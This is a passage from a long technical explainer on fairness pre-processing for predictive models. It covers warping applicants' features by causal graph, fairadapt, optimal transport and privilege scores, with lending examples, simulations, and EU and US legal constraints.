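| First woman | 1 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Second woman | 2 and 1 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Matching each feature separately gives both women combinations that no man has, so a model could still recognise the women. Optimal transport and matching along the causal graph both reproduce the men's pairs but assign them differently. Optimal transport gives the first woman the larger values because this makes the total squared distance 14 instead of 18. If savings affect how much people borrow, a lender following the causal graph would match savings first. The first woman has less savings than the second, so she receives savings of 3 and then the loan that goes with them among men.

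Fairadapt already transports one variable at a time in this way. In 2024, Agathe Fernandes Machado, Arthur Charpentier and Ewen Gallic developed the connection between causal graphs and transport under the name sequential transport.

The order of the variables affects who receives which values. If the lender matched loans first, the first woman would receive 4 and 4, but the women as a group would have the same pairs as the men in either order. So equality between the groups doesn't depend on the direction of the arrow between savings and loans, as long as the lender ranks the later variable among people with the same value of the earlier one. Omitting the arrow is riskier, because the lender would then match the two features separately. The graph for the German Credit data has no such arrow, so using it means assuming that savings and loan amounts are unrelated among people of the same age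 and gender.

Transport that ignores the graph also depends on the units. If the lender recorded savings in hundreds instead of thousands, differences in savings would dominate the distance, and the two women would swap values. Transport may also change a woman's age to shorten the total distance, although gender does not affect age. The lender could prevent this by transporting people only to others of the same age, but that again relies on a causal judgement.

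These differences can be small in practice. De Lara and colleagues compared optimal transport with a simple causal model on the entrance exam scores and college grades of American law students. The causal model shifted every black student's values by the same amounts to create a white counterpart. Transport gave fairly similar results. The causal model produced some grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. Transport avoided this by construction, but it matched some unusual students poorly.

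De Lara and colleagues also prove that the two approaches agree exactly for some causal models, including linear ones with additive errors. In these linear models, changing the protected attribute moves everyone by the same amount in the same direction, and no other way of matching people across the groups would give a smaller total squared distance. The causal graph matters more when the groups also differ in spread or in how their features relate to each other, as in the example of the two women.

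### Matching within ability levels and over time

Two papers from 2026 extend rank matching beyond a single warped table. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* applies it to a finished model's predictions and leaves the data unchanged. It assumes that a developer can recover a person's underlying ability from their features, and that ability does not depend on gender. Suppose a girl has a predicted grade of 70, which puts her at rank 0.6 among girls of her ability, and a boy at the same rank among boys of that ability has a predicted grade of 76. If there are as many girls as boys, both receive the average, 73.

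Matching within levels of ability is stricter than matching the groups as a whole. A model could give girls and boys the same overall distribution of grades while underrating able girls and overrating weaker ones. The stricter condition needs more data because few people have exactly the same ability, so the method has to group similar levels. The paper's bounds on the remaining unfairness and the added prediction error shrink roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving them takes about eight times as many records.

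*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* deals with decisions that affect later data. Its main example is a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, a system chooses between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor, based partly on the pain patients report. If Hispanic patients tend to report less pain, the system may give them fewer calls from counsellors. The call a patient gets one week can also affect their pain the next.

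The method therefore warps the records week by week. Suppose a Hispanic patient reports pain of 4 in the first week, which has rank 0.6 among Hispanic patients, and the same rank among non-Hispanic patients corresponds to pain of 5. For the second week, the method ranks the patient's pain among Hispanic patients who had pain of 4 in the first week and received the same call. It then finds the pain level at that rank among non-Hispanic patients who had pain of 5 and received that call. An error in the first week's warped value therefore carries over into the second week's.

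Fairadapt keeps one version of each person, but this method keeps a version for every group. It also averages the measure of success across the groups, weighted by group size. A standard learning algorithm then learns from these records which decisions to make. An earlier method for such decisions required additive errors, so a patient two points above expectation in one group also had to be two points above in the other. Matching ranks instead allows the groups to differ in spread.

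### Choosing an estimator

Residuals have a practical advantage for a data set as small as German Credit, because a forest has few women close to any one age to learn from, so its ranks will be rough. The residual-based method also gives the same result every time, which makes it easier to explain to an applicant why her warped loan amount is 2,400.

Fairadapt is more convincing when the data contain many yes-or-no variables, or when the spread of a variable changes differently in the two groups. It is also more convenient for a developer who wants to keep a resolving variable, because the software has a setting for it.

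Optimal transport without a causal graph suits a developer who cannot defend any causal order and whose features are mostly continuous. The developer still has to decide how heavily to weight a difference in savings relative to a difference in loan amount, and the data do not determine that choice either.

A lender can use different estimators for different variables because fairadapt and the residual-based method both go through the graph one variable at a time. For example, the lender could warp loan amounts with residuals and use random draws for savings and repayment labels.

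## Training on the warped data and scoring a new person

Whichever estimator it chooses, the lender trains a single model on one table containing recorded values for men and warped values for women.

### Training without a fairness rule

Bothmann and colleagues let the developer use any standard learning algorithm and tune it only for predictive performance. They assume that warping has already removed the effect of gender, so they leave fairness measures out of the training and gender out of the features.

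Leaving gender out also limits the damage if the assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose warping left women's labels a little worse than those of men with the same features. A model with a gender column would learn the difference and apply it to every woman, while a model without the column could learn it only to the extent that the other features predict gender.

For the German Credit data, Bothmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 800 of the 1,000 records and kept 200 for testing. A lender using such a split to compare several algorithms should estimate the group models from the training records alone and use them to warp the test records. Otherwise the test applicants' data would influence their own warped values, which never happens with a new applicant.

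### Training on recorded data instead

Plečko and Meinshausen recommend two ways of training after adaptation and discuss the risks of a third. In all three, the lender warps an applicant's features before scoring the applicant.

| | Features in training | Labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted training | warped | warped |
| Original training | recorded, including gender | recorded |
| Mixed training | warped | recorded |

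Original training differs from the biased procedure that warping should replace in how it scores a new person. With men as the baseline, the lender enters a woman's warped amount and savings and sets gender to male. The model then returns the chance of repayment for a man with those values. Adapted training estimates the same probability, because after warping, women's labels depend on their features in the same way men's do. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two methods would give identical scores.

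Gender must remain a feature in the original training. Suppose 70% of women and 80% of men with a certain record repay, and there are as many women as men with that record. A model without gender would predict 75% for all of them instead of the men's rate of 80%.

The two options can also differ when the model is simple. A logistic regression usually has one coefficient for savings, shared by men and women. If savings matter more for women's repayment than for men's, original training produces a coefficient between the two groups' values, while adapted training produces one that fits the men.

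Plečko and Meinshausen compared the two options on simulated data with no resolving variables, varying the baseline group's share from 10% to 90%. The options had similar AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and similar gaps in positive predictions. They suggest choosing by cross-validation, which means testing each option on records held back from training. With original training, the lender never warps the target, so it doesn't have to decide which women's defaults to turn into repayments, a practical advantage that their comparison doesn't measure.

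Mixed training can go wrong when there is a resolving variable. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men work part-time, the lender treats this as a free choice, and part-time work has no effect on repayment. Women repay 70% of the time and men 80%, entirely because of savings. After the lender warps savings, that column no longer explains the difference in the recorded labels, but part-time work still predicts them because part-time workers are more likely to be women. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and part-time work is unrelated to savings within each group, the model predicts repayment rates of 72.5% for part-time workers and 76.7% for everyone else. Women then score 1.7 percentage points lower than men on average because of a variable that doesn't affect repayment.

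Plečko and Meinshausen therefore propose an optional limit, under which the gap in average scores should not exceed the effect that the resolving variables have on the outcome. They prove that both recommended options satisfy this limit, but only for predicted probabilities. In one of their simulated examples, the groups' average probabilities differed by only about 0.16, but a cut-off at 0.5 accepted nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other. A lender that keeps a resolving variable therefore has to check approval rates as well.

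### Scoring a new applicant

Suppose a 30-year-old woman asks to borrow 2,250. The lender uses the group models and residuals it kept from training, which here come from the five women and five men in the earlier example.

1. The female model predicts 2,300 for her age, so her residual is −50.
2. Two of the five female residuals are −50 or lower, so her rank is 0.4.
3. The male residual at that rank is −500.
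4. The male model predicts 2,900 for her age, so her warped amount is 2,400.
5. The lender warps her savings in the same way and enters her age, warped amount and warped savings into the trained model.

Nobody knows yet whether she will repay, so the lender has no label to warp. For a man, the lender skips the first four steps and enters his recorded values.

The second step compares her only with women in the training data, which caps her warped amount. If she asked for 10,000, her residual would be 7,700, far above that of any woman in the data. Her rank would be 1, and her warped amount would be 2,900 + 900 = 3,800. The model would score her as if she had asked for 3,800, while a man who asked for 10,000 would be scored on 10,000. More training data make such cases rarer but don't remove the cap, so the lender needs a separate rule for requests outside the range it has seen.

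With fairadapt's random draws, a woman with small savings who applied twice on the same day could receive two different scores. The lender could avoid this by saving and reusing the first draw.

### Feeding the model recorded values

A lender that warps only the training data can still give two groups different average scores. In the earlier example, where 60% of women and 20% of men have small savings, the model learns the men's pattern, a 60% chance of repayment with small savings and 80% otherwise. Scoring new applicants on their recorded savings then brings back the original gap of 0.08 between the groups' average scores, which the lender can remove by warping those savings too.

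The shortcut still removes the direct effect of gender. If past loan officers rated women worse than men with the same records, the model doesn't repeat this, because it has learned how the officers rated men. Scoring on recorded features may be enough when the bias is mostly in the labels. It fails when the bias is mostly in the features, as it seems to be in the German Credit data, where savings changed most.

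A recruitment experiment fits this pattern. In *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, Rus, Yates and de Rijke tested CIF-Rank, which uses a causal graph to estimate how candidates' data would look if they belonged to a reference group. They trained a ranking model on the adjusted data but gave it unadjusted data for new candidates, because recruiters are often not allowed to use sensitive information. The protected gender's share of the top ten rose only from 30% to 32% on profiles from the job site XING, and from 20% to 22% on biographies collected from the web. In 17 of the 44 XING occupations, the already over-represented gender gained further. The unadjusted data may not be the only cause, since CIF-Rank changed the training data only slightly and sometimes estimated a bias opposite to the one among the new candidates.

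### Equal records, different scores

The lender has to know every applicant's gender to warp features at scoring time. Two people with identical records can then receive different scores. In the savings example, warping must move two thirds of the women with small savings into the other category to match the men's share of 20%. A woman whose entry changes gets a score of 0.80, while a man with the same recorded savings gets 0.60. If the threshold is 0.70, she receives the loan and he doesn't.

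In Bothmann and colleagues' view of fairness, these two are not equals, because the woman's savings would have been larger in the fair world. The man can reply, also accurately, that the lender would have approved him if he had been a woman with the same bank balance. Although the model has no gender column, the lender cannot truthfully tell him that gender played no part in the decision.

The procedure also gives applicants a reason to misstate their gender, and it has no group models for someone who is neither female nor male. Bothmann and colleagues use two categories for ease of presentation and consider adding more straightforward. The method does extend easily, but a small group would supply few residuals to rank anyone against.

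### When the lender does not know the group

A lender that doesn't know an applicant's group could guess it from the other features. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) finds that correcting predictions according to such a guess generally fails to make them fair. Suppose women score 0.10 lower than men on average, the guess is right for 80% of each group, and the lender adds 0.10 to the score of everyone it guesses is a woman. Women gain 0.08 on average and men gain 0.02, so a gap of 0.04 remains.

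The most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity without seeing the group still infers it, but as a matter of degree. It uses the quantity

Δ(x) = P(woman | x)/P(woman) − P(man | x)/P(man)

where x stands for a person's features. If these are equally common among women and men, Δ is zero and the person keeps the ordinary prediction. Other people's predictions move according to the sign and size of Δ. A woman whose record is more typical of men is therefore treated like the men with similar records, and may lose by the correction. Removing gender from the inputs does not stop a fair model from reacting to signs of it.

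Other methods change everyone's data by the same rule. Rus and colleagues tested two that need the protected attribute only in training. LFR describes each candidate as a mixture of typical profiles, chosen so that women and men are equally likely to match each profile. iFair is designed to keep candidates with similar qualifications close together regardless of gender. On the biographies, LFR raised the protected gender's share of the top ten from 20% to 26% and iFair raised it to 27%, both larger increases than CIF-Rank's. But a standard measure of ranking quality, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.77 with LFR and to 0.52 with iFair. On the XING profiles, LFR reached 32% and iFair stayed at the original 30%. A method that reorders the finished list, which requires each candidate's gender, reached 33% on the biographies and 38% on XING.

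*Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* does without individuals' groups even when computing the repair. The developer needs only the distribution of each feature among women and among men in the wider population, for instance from a census, and data that are an unbiased sample of that population. One map then applies to everyone, and it may split a recorded value into several weighted new ones. For the groups to end up with the same distribution, every new value j has to satisfy

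Σᵢ T(j | i) × (wᵢ − mᵢ) = 0

Here wᵢ and mᵢ are the shares of women and men with recorded value i, and T(j | i) is the share of people with value i who receive j.

This condition can be costly. Suppose savings have three levels:

| Savings | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | −20 points |

The differences cancel only if people with low and high savings receive the same mix of new values. The lender could then still recognise medium savings but could no longer tell low from high. Warping with known groups avoids this, because it can move a woman up without moving a man who has the same savings. The paper's partial repair keeps more of the information by tolerating some difference between the groups. Neither version helps where the population figures don't exist, as in France, which does not collect race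 or ethnicity even in its census.

### What European data law permits

Under European law, a lender must be allowed to process a protected attribute before it can use that attribute to treat applicants differently. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on this list, as Rus and colleagues note. A lender that warps by gender therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, but one that warps by ethnic origin needs an exception.

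The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for credit scoring of individuals, process special categories of personal data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The permission covered only these providers until the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

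The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot be used to correct the bias. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Warping a training set fits these conditions fairly well, because the lender uses ethnic origin to estimate the group models, warps the records and then deletes the column. Routine scoring fits much less well, because the lender needs the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as it uses the model. It is hard to call this use exceptional or to say when the lender has corrected the bias.

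A lender could argue that each application is a separate correction, and that it deletes the applicant's ethnic origin as soon as it has warped the features. The extension to organisations that only use AI systems gives this argument some support, since they often have no training data to correct. Article 4a also mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, so it covers more than one finished data set. But the lender would still have to show that no method without individual data could correct the bias, and group-blind methods make that harder to show.

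The history of the amendment also supports a narrow reading. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and that the law clearly limit its scope. Both paragraphs of the adopted text require strict necessity. On balance, Article 4a looks like a sound basis for warping training data and a weak one for warping every applicant's data. Even where it applies, it only permits the use of the data, and the resulting difference in treatment may still be unlawful.

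### American employment and credit law

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted job seekers' scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within their own racial group and reported these to employers. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

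Warping starts with the same calculation. If one of the features is a test score, warping it because of a job applicant's sex seems to be exactly what the Act forbids. The law is less clear about other features, such as years of experience, but the general ban on sex discrimination in employment still applies to them.

In credit, the difficulty begins with collecting the data. *Group-blind optimal transport* quotes guidance on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that guidance, creditors generally may not ask for an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is when they need the information to test compliance with fair lending rules. Most American lenders outside the mortgage business therefore lack the data to estimate separate models for women and men. Mortgage lenders do collect this information for monitoring, which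 is why Leininger and colleagues could study race in mortgage data. But Regulation B also generally forbids lenders to consider these attributes in a credit decision, even when they have them.

One way around the ban was the special purpose credit programme, which lets a lender serve a disadvantaged group under a written plan. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed to stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in such programmes. It also proposed to end liability under the credit law for disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another. An executive order of April 2025 had already made disparate impact a low priority for federal agencies.

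These changes weaken the case for warping. Disparate impact liability gave lenders a legal reason to reduce gaps that arise from features such as savings. Without it, lenders run less risk by ignoring those gaps, but if they warp applicants' features by sex, they still face the ban on treating men and women differently.

### Unlawful adjustment or corrected measurement

The case against warping is that the lender changes a person's record because of their group, and someone from another group with the same record can lose a loan as a result. Calling the change pre-processing makes no difference to that person. The lender's good intentions may not justify the change either, since the 1991 ban makes no exception for employers who want to help a disadvantaged group.

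Defenders can answer that identical records don't always mean the same thing. Suppose supervisors rate women five points lower than men who do equally good work. Then a woman rated 70 has performed as well as a man rated 75. Adding five points to her rating corrects an error, and leaving it alone would treat her unequally. This is a good argument when evidence from outside the ratings, such as measured output, shows the error.

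It does not apply to savings, which the bank has measured correctly. Warping them compensates for a disadvantage, which the law usually treats as positive action rather than as correcting a measurement error. EU law on equal treatment in goods and services lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, but a private lender cannot assume that this covers its scoring rule. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums on the basis of statistics.

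American employment law leaves little room for correcting a rating by group, even if the rating is biased. If the rating counts as a test result, replacing it with a better measure is safer. A developer can also warp the data only for training and score everyone on their recorded features, so that identical records always get the same score. This removes bias in past decisions without asking applicants for their gender, but it doesn't remove the effect of unequal savings.

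## Checking the warped data and recognising failure

A lender can't compare its warped data with the fair world, because nobody has records from that world. Researchers can make the comparison in a simulation, where they generate both worlds. On real data, a lender has to rely on indirect signs, and some serious errors don't produce any.

### A simulation with a known fair world

Bothmann and colleagues generated artificial applicants from the credit graph. In their simulated actual world, gender affected loan amount, savings and risk. In the fair world, the women's values came from the men's distributions. Both worlds contained the same people with the same genders and ages. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each with 10,000 training applicants and 1,000 test applicants, and applied both residual-based warping and fairadapt.

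| | Residual-based warping | fairadapt |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between men's and women's scores (0.112 before warping) | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Range of the gap in 95% of runs | −0.015 to 0.012 | −0.027 to 0.029 |
| Average correlation with people's ranks in the fair world | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Runs in which a test found the wrong distribution of amounts | 0% | 9% |
| Runs in which a test found the wrong distribution of savings | 0.4% | 28% |
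| Runs in which a test found the wrong distribution of risk | 0% | 18% |

Both methods closed the gap on average, but fairadapt's results were spread about twice as widely across runs. This spread matters more to a lender than the average does, because a lender warps its data only once.

The tests in the last three rows should raise a false alarm in about 5% of runs even when the distributions match. Rates near zero are lower than they should be, probably because the warped data and the fair world contained the same people, whereas the tests assume two independent samples. This makes the tests less likely to detect a real difference, so the 28% for fairadapt's savings is more worrying than it looks.

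The comparison also favoured residual-based warping. It used gamma and logistic regressions as its group models, the same kinds of model that had generated the data, while fairadapt ran on its default settings. A real lender couldn't choose its models this way, because it doesn't know what kind of model generated its data.

The advantage disappeared in a later simulation with only 1,000 records per data set. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues used both methods to estimate how much each person's score differs between the actual and the fair world. The mean squared error was 0.012 with residuals and 0.011 with fairadapt. Both correspond to a typical error of about 0.11 per person, roughly as large as the gap between women and men in the main simulation.

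### When the graph is wrong

Bothmann and colleagues also tested what happens when the causal graph lacks an arrow. They generated data in which gender affected the age at which people applied for a loan, but warped the data as if gender had no effect on age, so women's ages stayed as recorded. Each ratio in the table is the women's rate divided by the men's.

| | Right graph, residuals | Wrong graph, residuals | Wrong graph, fairadapt | Visible on real data |
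|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores before warping | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.172 | yes |
| Gap in average scores after warping | −0.002 | 0.036 | 0.056 | yes |
| Ratio of positive prediction rates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | yes |
| Ratio of false positive rates | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.09 | yes |
| Rank correlation with the fair world | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.82 | no |
| Runs in which a test found no error in the average change of women's scores | 81% | 7% | 1% | no |

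Residual-based warping still removed about four fifths of the gap. The last row shows the damage most clearly, but computing it requires knowing the fair world. The rank correlation even rose, which Bothmann and colleagues attribute to the stronger discrimination in this version of the simulation. A high correlation therefore does not prove that the graph is right.

An analyst without data from the fair world could still notice the remaining gap in average scores. With residuals, the gap was between 0.020 and 0.051 in 95% of runs, so chance alone would rarely explain it. Checking demographic parity at the approval threshold would not have revealed the problem, because the model made positive predictions equally often for women and men.

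The false positive rates did show a problem. Among people whose warped label was bad, the model rated women as good risks 29% less often than men. Warping had made this measure worse, since in the recorded data the model rated women as good risks 8% more often. But with fairadapt, the ratio of women's false positive rate to men's was 1.09 under either graph, so an analyst who looked only at false positives would have missed the error.

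To find the source of a remaining gap, the lender can compare women and men of the same age. If their scores match, the gap comes from the difference in ages, and the lender has to find out why the ages differ. If gender affects when people apply for a loan, for instance through interrupted careers, the lender can either add an arrow from gender to age and warp age as well, or treat age as a resolving variable and accept the gap. If the ages differ only because one branch supplied most of the women's records, the lender needs a better sample.

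It can also test part of the graph before warping. Five variables form ten pairs, and the credit graph connects eight of them with arrows. The two missing arrows are claims that the data can contradict:

- Women and men have the same distribution of ages.
- Among people of the same gender and age, savings are unrelated to the loan amount.

Testing the ages would have exposed the error in this simulation. The graph allows any relationship within each of the eight connected pairs, so these data can't show that an arrow points the wrong way or that a hidden factor affects both variables.

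### Hidden common causes and selective records

Bothmann and colleagues assume that the data include every common cause of the mediators and the target. Suppose that repayment depends only on family help, which the lender doesn't record. People with help repay 90% of the time and people without it 50%. People with help also tend to save more. Among men, 75% of those with larger savings have help, compared with 25% of those with small savings. The lender therefore sees men with larger savings repay 80% of the time and men with small savings 60%, and its model uses savings to predict repayment even though savings have no effect on it.

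If warping changes the savings entry of a woman without family help from small to not small, her score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, although her chance of repaying is 50% in either world. Comparing the groups after warping would not reveal this error, because the women's savings and scores can match the men's perfectly.

The best remedy is to record the missing factor. If that is impossible, the lender can vary its assumption, for example by supposing that half of the relationship between savings and repayment comes from family help. It can then recompute the scores and count how many applicants cross the approval threshold. If many do, it should not rely on the warped scores to decide individual cases.

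Leininger and colleagues name selection bias as another case in which a graph of the recorded variables is not enough. A lender usually knows the repayment outcome only for applicants it approved. If past officers approved only exceptionally reliable women, the women in the data may repay as often as the men. There would then be no gap in the labels for warping to remove, even though the officers rejected women they would have approved had they been men. A difference in past approval rates between women and men with similar applications is a warning sign. To correct for selection bias, the lender needs information about rejected applicants, which it could get by approving a small random sample of them.

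### Comparing two worlds in real data

Comparing the groups column by column is the simplest check on real data. In the Wisconsin mortgage data, residual-based warping equalised the shares of Black and white applicants with a high debt ratio. In the same experiment by Leininger and colleagues, fairadapt lowered the Black applicants' share only from 70.2% to 66.5%, about halfway to the white applicants' 62.9%. A remaining difference isn't always an error, because the groups may differ in age or another variable that the method doesn't adjust, so the lender should repeat the comparison among people of the same age.

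Bothmann and colleagues trained one model on the recorded German Credit data and another on the warped version, then compared each person's two scores. Every woman in the test set scored higher after warping, and young women gained the most. Young men also gained a little.

The researchers also listed the people whose scores changed most. With residual-based warping, the four women at the top were aged 20 to 22 and gained 0.20 or 0.21 each. They included the 22-year-old whose score rose from 0.58 to 0.79. With fairadapt, the top four were different women, aged 24, 26, 27 and 37, who gained between 0.21 and 0.28.

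The methods do agree on the kind of person. All eight women had small savings, and the method changed that entry for each of them. Savings moved more than any other feature under both residual-based warping and fairadapt, with a normalised shift of 0.28 under fairadapt. This is reasonable evidence that savings account for most of the gender difference in these features. However, it does not reliably show which woman gender has disadvantaged most, so a lender should not use such a list to decide whom to compensate.

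### Two or three women

Bothmann and colleagues report that test accuracy for women rose from 71% on the recorded data to 75% on the warped data, while accuracy for men fell from 71% to 70%. They present the rise as better performance for the disadvantaged group, but it amounts to only two or three more correct predictions. The test set contained 200 people, about 62 of them women, so 71% means about 44 correct predictions for women and 75% means 46 or 47. With a group this small, the standard error of each accuracy is about six percentage points. Fairadapt's accuracy for women was 69%, roughly one correct prediction fewer than on the recorded data.

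The two accuracies are also measured against different labels. Suppose warping raises the share of good labels among women from 65% to 72%. A useless model that rates every woman as a good risk would then gain seven percentage points of accuracy among women. Bothmann and colleagues warn that neither model is better, since each describes a different world.

The group measures have the same problem. A model trained on the recorded German Credit data passed one of the five ratio checks described earlier, and a model trained without the gender column passed three. The models trained on warped data passed five when the warping used residuals and four when it used fairadapt. If 20 women in the test set are labelled bad credit risks, changing one prediction moves their false positive rate by five percentage points, which can be enough to change whether a model passes a check.

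A lender can recognise this problem by counting the people in each group, since a small percentage of a large dataset can still be many people. Black applicants made up only 5.2% of the Wisconsin mortgage data, but that was about 4,400 people. Repeating the random split many times also shows how much the results depend on who happens to be in the test set. If the results vary widely, the lender needs more records or simpler group models.

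### Judging the direction of a change

The COMPAS example in *What Is Fairness?* shows that a plausible result can prove little. When Bothmann, Peters and Bischl warped the data toward white defendants, one 63-year-old man's number of prior offences fell from 23 to 15. A reduction is plausible if police record a larger share of the offences committed by non-white people.

Nobody can check whether 15 is the right number of prior offences. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl accept that on real data one can judge warping only qualitatively, for example by asking whether the changes go in the expected direction. A reduction to 10 or 20 would also pass that test.

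They also discuss calibration across subgroups. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of reoffending do reoffend, and this should hold within subgroups such as young women or older men as well as for everyone together. On warped data, checking calibration can reveal that a model fits one subgroup badly, but it can't detect labels that warping got wrong, because a model can be perfectly calibrated to wrong labels.

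### Privilege scores and their intervals

In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues define a person's privilege score as their predicted probability in the actual world minus their predicted probability in the fair world. The 22-year-old woman's estimated score is 0.58 − 0.79 = −0.21, and the negative sign means that gender has put her at a disadvantage.

They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random samples of the data:

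1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Estimate the group models, warp the sample and train one model on the recorded values and another on the warped values.
3. Compute the person's privilege score.
4. Repeat this 100 times. The middle 90% of the scores form a 90% interval.

In 50 simulated data sets of 1,000 people each, the intervals contained the true score about 97% of the time with residuals and 98% with fairadapt. They were therefore somewhat wider than necessary, averaging about 0.29 with either method. If the German Credit estimates are similarly uncertain, the 22-year-old's interval runs from about −0.36 to −0.06. Gender has probably disadvantaged her, but how much is unclear. For a woman with a score of −0.10, the interval would include zero.

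These intervals do not account for errors in the graph. When Bothmann and colleagues again left out an effect of gender on age, fairadapt's scores were off by 0.037 on average, but its intervals still contained the true score 94% of the time because they were so wide. The intervals for the average shift between the two worlds were much narrower, and with residuals only 31% of them contained the true value. More data would narrow every interval without correcting the graph, so a large lender could become very confident of a wrong result. A lender that learns the graph from data can capture some of the missing uncertainty by relearning the graph in every bootstrap sample.

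### Tracing the source of a disadvantage

A privilege score can also show which features a disadvantage passes through. Let π be the model trained on recorded data and φ the model trained on warped data. If x stands for a person's recorded features and x̃ for the warped ones, the score is

π(x) − φ(x̃) = [π(x) − π(x̃)] + [π(x̃) − φ(x̃)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing her features, and the second is the effect of changing the model. Bothmann and colleagues prefer this split to one that applies φ to the recorded features, because those features may lie outside the range of φ's training data.

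Suppose the model π gives the 22-year-old 0.58 on her recorded features, 0.56 if only her loan amount changes, 0.70 if only her savings change and 0.70 if both do. Changing her savings adds 0.12 if that comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so the contribution of savings is the average, 0.13. By the same rule, the contribution of the loan amount is −0.01. These averages are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among its causes. They add up to 0.12 of her total gain of 0.21. The other 0.09 comes from the change of model.

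Bothmann and colleagues divide this last part into a general shift, the same for everyone, and an individual remainder. They applied the method to mortgage approvals, with white applicants as the reference group, and to the bar exam results of American law students, with non-Black students as the reference group. The table gives averages for the disadvantaged group under residual-based warping.

| | Privilege score | Through the features | General shift | Individual remainder |
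|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, Louisiana | −0.249 | −0.067 | −0.082 | −0.101 |
| Mortgages, Wisconsin | −0.102 | 0.020 | −0.011 | −0.111 |
| Mortgages, New York County | −0.039 | 0.018 | −0.015 | −0.042 |
| Law school | −0.149 | −0.133 | −0.005 | −0.010 |

In the mortgage data, loan amount, debt ratio and loan purpose explain little of the disadvantage. A large unexplained remainder suggests either that lenders discriminate directly or that the data lack an important mediator, such as credit history. An auditor who finds one can't distinguish these explanations from the calculation alone, and so should ask for the lenders' complete files.

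In the law school data, the admission test accounts for −0.111 of the −0.149. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise scores on this test. This follows only if the test scores themselves affect bar exam results. If test scores and bar results both mainly reflect earlier schooling, coaching students for the admission test would narrow the gap in test scores but leave most of the gap in bar results.

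A newer version of the work by Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2026) adds a training method that reduces privilege scores while fitting the model. A developer who uses this method needs another way to check the result, because the training already optimises for low scores.

### Impossible values and traces of the group

The most extreme privilege scores are the most suspect. In the New York County data, the lowest score belonged to a woman over 62 who had asked for 15,000 dollars. Residual-based warping changed the amount to −84,770 dollars and her loan purpose, where 1 stands for a home purchase and 0 for anything else, to −0.22. The models gave her an approval probability of 0.32 before warping and 0.87 after, but the second figure is for a loan that can't exist.

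The Louisiana results suggest that warped values can reveal an applicant's race to the model. The six applicants with the lowest scores had identical records, and warping changed their loan purpose from 1 to 0.24. Their predicted chance of approval rose from 0.18 to 1.00, although lenders in the state approved only 71% of white applicants. Every white applicant has a purpose of exactly 0 or 1, so an entry of 0.24 marks an applicant as not white, and a flexible model can learn a separate approval rate for people with fractional entries.

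Fairadapt assigns only whole values to such features, and its results support this explanation. In Louisiana, the disadvantaged group's average privilege score was almost the same with both methods (−0.249 with residuals and −0.243 with fairadapt), but the lowest 5% of scores were below −0.815 with residuals and below −0.451 with fairadapt. The methods also differ in other ways, so fractional entries may not be the only cause.

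A lender can look for such traces by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the warped features. If warping has worked and the graph is right, the model should do no better than chance on new records, with an AUC near 0.5. Fractional entries would immediately reveal the group, as would women's ages in the simulation with the wrong graph.

The remedies are fairly simple. The lender can turn fractional entries into whole values before training, take logarithms of loan amounts and mark any warped value outside the reference group's range. If many applicants have marked values, the two groups overlap too little for a reliable comparison, and the lender should not base decisions about those applicants on the warped scores.

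### Several protected attributes at once

Removing the effect of one protected attribute can leave the effect of another in place. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white men, 65% of white women, 55% of Black men and 45% of Black women. If it warps Black applicants' data toward that of white applicants of the same gender, the rates for Black men and Black women rise to 70% and 65%. This closes the racial gap, but women of both races are still five points behind men.

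This matters in the mortgage experiments, which warped only by race. Leininger and colleagues note that gender could also count as protected in their data. In Louisiana, the applicants with the lowest privilege scores were young women who were not white. *Privilege Scores* analyses race and gender separately for the law students because, according to Bothmann and colleagues, current pre-processing methods can't handle several protected attributes together.

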